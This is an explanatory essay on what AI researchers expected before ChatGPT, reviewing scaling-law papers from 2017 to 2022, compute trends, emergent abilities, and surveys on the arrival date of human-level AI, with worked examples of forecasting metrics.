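# What AI researchers expected before 2023, and what the public and policymakers knew

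## The question, the period and the basic terms

Much of the change in artificial intelligence (AI) between 2012 and 2022 came from neural networks, a family of methods that developers ran on more and more computing power. In 2012 the notable result was a program that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. By the end of 2022 anyone with a web browser could hold a conversation with ChatGPT, a program from the company OpenAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the leading systems of early 2026 passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine and wrote working software from simple prompts, which the leading systems could not do reliably when ChatGPT came out.

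Some AI researchers had come to expect something of the kind before it happened. People mostly rely on memory to judge how many did, how confident they were, what they said in public, and how far legislators, officials and ordinary people shared the expectation. Memory is a poor guide here because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. The contemporaneous record is better evidence. It consists of documents that date from the time they describe, such as research papers, surveys, emails, testimony and polls. The period ends on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, because what people saw afterwards influenced almost everyone's later opinions about AI.

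### Training, language models and scale

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network's output is useless. Training means feeding in an example, comparing the output with the right answer, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeating this many millions of times. Nobody writes rules for recognizing a face, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

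A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The right answer is already in the text, so developers do not need many people to label examples. After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers. This shorter stage is called fine-tuning.

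Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size (the number of parameters), its training data and the computing power used to train it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and a simple calculation gives an estimate for a language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes this calculation for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or a little over 3 × 10²³.

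*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over five years, the older rate multiplies compute by eight and the newer one by about a thousand. The paper also identified a separate group of models, beginning in late 2015, that large companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time, though Sevilla and colleagues were not confident about where to separate this group from the rest.

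Analysts at the time disagreed even about how fast compute had grown in the past. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found a doubling time of 3.4 months, and a 2021 analysis that found a doubling time of more than two years for the period from 2018 to 2020. According to the 2021 analysis, growth had stalled, since GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of the most demanding model of 2017. A careful reader in 2021 could therefore have concluded either that compute was growing explosively or that the growth was over. How much extra compute improves performance is a separate question, which researchers tried to answer with fitted formulas known as scaling laws.

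### From photographs to ChatGPT

The usual starting point is a 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 18.9% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than the previous record. Graphics chips made the training faster, so computing power was a factor from the start.

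In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game Go match in Seoul. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described Lee as the best player of the past decade. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), his running account of the match, says the achievement came "a decade earlier than many predicted".

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarize and answer questions at a rudimentary level, without training specific to those tasks.

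GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters. Its novelty was what Brown and colleagues called few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about trivia, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat the best systems researchers had trained for the task. It did badly on some other tasks, including some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

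ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a History.com entry, records that date as the start of the fastest growth of any technology product up to then. The engineering was less new. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and explained that it was fine-tuned from a model that had finished training early that year, so most of the underlying capability had existed for months before the public encountered it.

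OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT's reception. Willison (2023), a blogger on software, reproduces a press account in which some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the response "definitely surprising", as IT World Canada reported. These remarks show that Murati's colleagues misjudged how many people would want the product. They are often cited as proof that even the builders did not see modern AI coming, but someone can misjudge demand while judging quite accurately what the model can do.

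### Four things a person might have expected

"Expecting progress" is a loose phrase, and much of the disagreement about who foresaw what comes from running its meanings together.

The weakest expectation a person could have held was about direction, that machines would keep getting better at tasks people do. Few people working in AI would have denied this. Expecting a particular speed is a stronger commitment. The predictions Hassabis had in mind in 2016 were right about the direction, that a program would one day beat the best Go players, but wrong about the speed by about ten years.

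Expectations about method concern whether larger versions of existing networks would be enough to bring about the progress, or whether the field would need new ideas. OpenAI took a public position on this in its GPT-2 announcement, writing that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data." It offered this as a hypothesis about scores on tasks such as translation and summarization, which is consistent with thinking that such models would level off well short of human ability.

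Most surveys were about when human-level AI would arrive, and the answer depends on the definition. The main surveys of researchers used the term "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though each speaker tends to mean something slightly different by it.

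A person can hold one of these expectations without another. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the 2012 image paper and had worked on neural networks for decades, so hardly anyone had backed the method for longer. Yet Hinton told The New York Times (2023), about machines becoming smarter than people, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." Hinton largely expected the method to work but, by his own account, did not expect recent AI to arrive so soon.

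### Three things "awareness" might mean

The same problem arises with the public and with governments. In the weakest sense, being aware of a development means having heard of it. Many people were aware of AI in this sense in 2016, when, according to Google DeepMind, over 200 million people watched AlphaGo's match. But someone can watch a program win at Go and conclude only that computers are good at board games. Expecting a development means having some belief about what comes next, which a poll asking people whether they have heard of AI does not measure.

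Treating a development as a priority is different again, because it takes time, money or political effort away from something else. In 2019 OpenAI urged governments to start or expand programmes to monitor AI's effects on society and measure how fast its capabilities were advancing. An official could have agreed with that request and still ranked it below data protection or the next budget. A government's inaction is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, just as mentions of AI in its documents are weak evidence that anyone there expected much from it.

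### Three accounts of who knew

According to one account, insiders foresaw the advance and outsiders did not. Some evidence from before the advance supports this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that several participants were optimistic that the trends would continue "even for models much larger than GPT-3". This is good evidence that people voiced the view well before ChatGPT, but poor evidence of how common it was, since "several" is imprecise and people who attend a workshop on GPT-3 are not a representative sample of the field. If the account is right, the private records of AI laboratories should show more confidence than outsiders had, and probably more than the laboratories expressed in public.

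On a rival account, most researchers were surprised too. The presenter of WNYC Studios' radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton* said neural networks had led to "a future that nobody expected", but the workshop shows that this is too strong. Hinton more cautiously told The New York Times that a few people believed machines could overtake human intelligence, while most thought it was a long way off. But he said this in 2023, after changing his mind, and was summarising other people's beliefs from memory. Surveys from the time are the proper test. If the rival account is right, they should show that most researchers gave distant dates or doubted that scaling would achieve much, and forecasts from before 2022 should have underestimated progress.

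The remaining account is that the facts were public but few people paid attention to them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field that anyone could download, described GPT-3, remarked on the "surprising behavior" that came with greater scale, and reproduced a chart in which average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size. OpenAI had published its hypothesis about compute and data on its own website two years earlier. Secrecy cannot explain why people missed these particular facts. If inattention explains it, hearings, strategies and newspapers from before 2023 should describe the trend accurately, and those descriptions should have had little effect.

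More than one of these accounts could be true. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and there were many thousands of AI researchers, so a small group may well have foreseen a good deal while most of their colleagues were as surprised as anyone else. The answer depends heavily on who counts as an insider and on whether they foresaw a direction, a speed, a method or a date.

### Medians, probabilities and the Brier score

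Surveys usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five researchers expect human-level AI in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2080 and 2200. The median is 2050. The average is 2081 because one answer is very late, and if anyone had answered "never", there would be no average. Taking the median is also a common way to combine many people's predictions into one aggregate forecast. But the median doesn't show how widely the answers vary, and it could be 2050 whether the researchers nearly all agreed or disagreed wildly.

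A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. The number shows how strongly the forecaster believes the event will happen, which "I think it will" does not. Such a forecast is hard to score afterwards because neither outcome alone shows that 70% was right or wrong.

The standard solution comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", that is, announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. The Brier score, in the form now usual, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For several forecasts, the score is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 70%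 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 100% to look decisive gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25.

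Brier tried the method on ten forecasts of rain. On today's scale, which is half as long as his, the forecaster scored just under 0.10. Someone who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and so said 30% each time, would have scored 0.21. The difference measures the forecaster's skill at telling one occasion from another.

AI forecasters have had far fewer questions to answer than weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. The answers also tend to be correlated, since one strong new model can settle half a dozen questions at once. A single bad score therefore proves little. If a researcher in 2020 gave some capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2022 and it arrived, the score is 0.64, which is very poor, but 20% may have been a sensible estimate given what anyone could know at the time.

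## Published research on scaling, 2017 to 2022

By November 2022, the public evidence on scaling came mainly from five publications, the earliest almost five years old. All were free to download. They measured different things, and none gave a date for human-level AI or listed the skills that larger models would acquire.

### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ran an early broad test of scaling in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They retrained leading neural networks for four tasks (translating German into English, predicting text, classifying photographs and transcribing speech) on subsets of their usual training data. The smallest subsets held a thousandth of the data or less, and each subset was roughly twice the size of the one before. For most of the tasks, the team also searched for the network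 size that made the fewest errors at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

On all four tasks, the error followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by a given factor always cut the error by the same proportion. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. For networks that predicted the next word, the exponent was −0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by about 4.4%. Existing theory had suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1, in which case each doubling would have cut the error by 29% or 50%.

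The improvement was dependable, but at the measured rate, halving a word predictor's error would take almost 40,000 times as much data. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, an image network did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected error to stop falling eventually as data increased, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no certain answer. They had not reached that limit on any real task, so they could not say how far the trend would continue.

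The Baidu team also reported that better network designs moved the whole line down without making it steeper. If that were true in general, a better design would bring a one-off gain, and only scale would keep improving results. This now looks wrong for the design that mattered most, the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes later experiments in which the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM for the same result in small training runs, and 28 times less in runs a hundred times larger, which means its line was steeper. The Baidu paper could not have shown this, because it tested its language results on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, and on a close relative.

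### OpenAI's compute trend

After Hestness and colleagues studied the effect of more data, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) examined how fast developers were increasing the computing power they used. OpenAI staff estimated the training compute of well-known systems since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, the 2012 image network, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) The staff aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold increase in the main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

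Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) reported the result in the technology trade press the next day. Its headline gives the original figure, as does AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months.

Correcting the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months makes a large difference over five years because the growth is exponential. Five years is 60 months, or about 17.1 doublings at 3.5 months each, which multiplies compute by roughly 145,000. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, compute grows by a factor of about 205,000 over the same period.

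OpenAI saw its chart as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Its staff wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", at least in existing areas of research. They also thought the growth could continue, because start-ups were designing chips specially for AI, companies already owned far more chips for running networks than anyone was using to train one, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but it did not predict that the trend would continue.

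The main argument for expecting this growth to stop was on the same page. Chips had improved, but most of the growth came from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and no budget can grow tenfold a year for long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. If it cost $5 million, 145,000 times as much hardware would cost $725 billion at constant prices, and still about $130 billion if the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years.

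In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) estimated that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 more years. But he also noted that 3.5 more years would take the largest experiments past one estimate of the computation in eighteen years of human thought. A reader could therefore believe that the trend was unsustainable and still take it as a sign that a major development was close. Ben Garfinkel (2018), however, argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if compute had grown much faster than people realized, each unit had produced less progress than they realized, so they should expect less from further growth. Witnesses soon cited the trend in testimony before Congress, where the difference between these interpretations was easy to miss.

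Later measurements found slower growth. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts it at four to five times a year, close to the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022. The table shows how much difference the slower growth makes over five years.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, corrected | 3.4 months | 12 times | 205,000 times |
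| AI Impacts, quoting OpenAI's original figure | 3.5 months | 11 times | 145,000 times |
| Epoch AI, upper figure | 5.2 months | 5 times | 3,100 times |
| Epoch AI, lower figure | 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| OpenAI, for 1959 to 2012 | about 24 months | 1.4 times | 6 times |

Anyone who extended the 2018 trend line for five years would therefore have overestimated training compute by a factor of roughly 50 to 140. GPT-3 came out about 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At a doubling every 3.5 months, the compute used in the largest training run should have grown more than 400-fold by then, but the 2021 analysis found only 1.5-fold growth. The 2018 line was probably too steep partly because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its year. The sceptics were right that the pace could not last, but compute still grew four- to fivefold a year, which is very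 fast.

### The formula for loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, connected training compute to model performance. The team trained a large set of Transformer language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text.

They measured the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%.

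When the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the loss follows

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. With one petaflop/s-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66, and with ten it gives 2.37, which is 11% lower. The starting point makes no difference, because ten times the compute always multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance that the model gives to the right token rises from about 7.0% to 9.4%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million.

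Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to think that an 11% reduction in loss from ten times the compute might be worth more than it sounds. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero, and the distance to the lowest possible loss may matter more than the total. They guessed, very tentatively, that the lowest possible loss for their text was about 1.7. If so, going from 10 to 100 petaflop/s-days would cut the total loss by 11% but close almost 40% of the remaining gap.

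The paper also found that the loss depended heavily on a network's size but very little on its shape. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by a few percent at most. For each tenfold increase in compute, the paper recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data. A laboratory that followed this advice would build very large models and stop training them early.

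Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their formulas must eventually fail. If data grows as slowly as their recipe says, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, so at least one of them must be wrong by that point. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and called it many orders of magnitude away. More generally, a fitted curve may not hold outside the conditions it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" whose slope can change from one experimental setting to another.

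### GPT-3 as a test

Four months later, GPT-3 provided a test of the formula well outside its original range. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest more than 100 times the size of any model in the January paper. Brown and colleagues reported that the loss stayed close to a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, within a factor of three of the predicted breakdown point.

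This was the strongest public evidence for scaling before 2022, because the formula came before the result. The formula predicted loss, but individual skills improved much less evenly. Given a few worked examples, the full GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions, and only about 10% of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones. On a test called WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest model did no better than chance.

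Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up models of this kind might eventually reach the limits of next-token prediction as a training method, or might already be reaching them. They did not present their result as proof that scale would be enough. Over the next two years, sceptics and enthusiasts both quoted the paper accurately in their essays.

### Chinchilla and the correction of the recipe

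In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the field had been using its compute inefficiently. The team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest loss at each of a range of compute budgets. Three ways of analysing the runs all indicated that size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

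Given 100 times the compute, the 2020 advice was to make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times the data, while the 2022 advice was to increase each tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how the earlier team had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower it gradually so that it reaches its minimum as training ends. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have and hid the value of extra data. Later researchers have argued that other details of the 2020 set-up mattered more, but the 2022 advice has held up better.

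DeepMind tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two used nearly the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better on almost every task tested. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60%.

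The paper implied that developers could greatly improve on the giant models of 2020 and 2021 without using more compute. It also implied that further scaling would require far more text. According to its findings, a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 had used, and it was unclear where developers would find enough good text for much larger models.

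Kaplan and colleagues correctly found that loss falls smoothly with compute, but their advice on how to allocate it was mistaken, and laboratories followed that advice for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this mistake as the one big exception to a general rule that developers set up their Transformers about as well as they could.

### Why a smooth curve did not predict skills

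Loss is an average over billions of tokens. Most of them have nothing to do with any particular skill, such as arithmetic, so a model could become much better at adding numbers without any visible change in the average. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues examined how a model's loss improves predictably with scale while its specific skills do not. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stays near zero through most of the range of model sizes and then rises sharply. They argued that predictable loss makes the expense of a larger model easier to justify, because a company can be fairly sure the model will be better in general. They also argued that the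 company cannot know in advance which skills the model will have, and that users may go on discovering new abilities, including harmful ones, after release.

Four months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's scores on arithmetic problems began to climb at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as many, so a forecaster could not have used the threshold for one family to predict the threshold for another.

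Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla scored above chance on WiC, a test of word meaning. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right. Then Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training, scored above chance. Scores had stayed flat across eight models in 2020, so it was reasonable then to think that scale would not help on this test, but that turned out to be wrong.

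In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size, from 30% to 50%, 70% and 95%. The test gives credit only when all four digits are right. If the digits are independent, the chance of that is the single-digit chance raised to the fourth power, or about 1%, 6%, 24% and 81%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks involved just two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

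This explains many of the jumps well, and Wei and colleagues had themselves observed that a model's loss on a task often improves before its score does. But it is less helpful for forecasting. People who use a model for arithmetic want the right answer, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. Researchers also produced the partial-credit curves afterwards, when they already knew which tasks had shown a jump. To use the method in 2020, a forecaster would have had to choose the task, find a finer measure for it, and guess how far the curve would go. Someone could perhaps have done this for arithmetic, but hardly anyone tried, and the published loss curves were no substitute.

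When the MMLU benchmark came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, compared with 32.4% for GPT-2 and 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A reader in 2020 could not have predicted from the formula for loss whether such a score was three years away or fifteen.

### What has become clear since

For GPT-4, OpenAI's staff fitted the same type of loss curve, with a minimum loss added, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they used the curve shortly after training began to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its staff knew this before ChatGPT came out. The public learned it in March 2023.

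Loss has turned out to matter less than it seemed to in 2020. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though almost three years separate them. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The 2020 formula does not cover those stages. Loss then began to matter again. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than before. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted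 which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since shifted his emphasis to algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that it has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is at most about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3 six years earlier.

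Epoch AI found a larger role for scale in the earlier period, attributing to it about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade. The two statements cover different years and different measures of progress, so they can both be right. Together they suggest that people who expected growing compute to bring rapid progress were right about the progress but only partly right about its cause. Compute grew more slowly than the 2018 chart implied, and better methods made up much of the difference. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, which over five years is equivalent to a 243-fold increase in compute.

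Credit for progress can't be divided neatly between compute and ideas, because some ideas only help at scale. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run, and so does the advantage of Chinchilla's recipe over the one from 2020. Forethought points out that the measured gains from these two changes would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

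## Surveys of when researchers expected human-level AI

Surveys show what researchers in general believed better than the published papers on scaling do, because the organizers wrote to everyone on a list instead of relying on people who had chosen to speak up. Between 2012 and the release of ChatGPT, four large surveys asked when human-level AI would arrive. A fifth, from autumn 2023, shows how the answers changed afterwards.

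At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

### Five surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They wrote to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of these 549 people, 170 replied (31%). Each estimated the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

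That date probably reflects who was sampled more than what the field as a whole expected. Attendees of the conferences on general AI sent 42% of the replies, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, but only 29 of them replied.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had a better sample. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the team contacted the 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) replied, and a random sample of those who did not reply differed little from the respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country.

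This survey introduced the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which machines must beat human workers at every task. In aggregate, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. Forecasts did not differ clearly by seniority or citation count.

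In late 2019, after GPT-2 but before GPT-3, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (20%) replied, and they could use 296 of those replies for the forecasts. Their definition was easier to meet, since machines had only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast still gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

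Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but there is no sign that three years of progress, including the Transformer and GPT-2, had made these researchers expect HLMI sooner.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is the most useful survey of opinion before ChatGPT. It ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old and DeepMind had already published its Chinchilla results. The organizers contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 conferences and received 738 replies (17%). They used the 2016 definition and almost all the 2016 questions. The aggregate forecast for human-level AI was 2060.

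In October 2023 the organizers repeated the survey on a larger scale, offering each participant $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The forecast date for HLMI was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. It had moved by only one year in the six years before the summer of 2022.

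| Survey | Dates | Replies | What machines had to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 to May 2013 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | May to June 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept 2019 to March 2020 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
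| AI Impacts | June to Aug 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

The wider sample in the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two, does not seem to explain the change. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full group. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also tested the thirteen-year shift among respondents who had answered in the same format, and found it highly significant. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and there was a great deal of press coverage. Researchers gave the 2047 estimate after ChatGPT's release, so it is a mistake to cite it as what they believed beforehand.

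The flat stretch from 2016 to 2022 is harder to interpret. A researcher whose date stayed at 2060 for those six years may have expected everything that happened, including GPT-3, and so had no reason to revise it, or may have paid little attention. The jump in 2023 suggests that many respondents had paid little attention, because the model behind ChatGPT had finished training before the 2022 survey began and most of what it could do was already public. But GPT-4 was new evidence, so some of the jump may have been a reasonable response to it.

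### How three answers become a curve

In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave their probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full curve.

The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero and rises toward 100%, and two numbers set its position and steepness. The analysts chose the two numbers that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year, and the year in which this average reached 50% became the headline date.

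Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 30% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and 99%, 45% and 21% by 2050. The averages are 45% and 55%, so the aggregate forecast passes 50% in about 2045. But the first researcher's forecast passes 50% before 2040, and the other two pass it after 2050.

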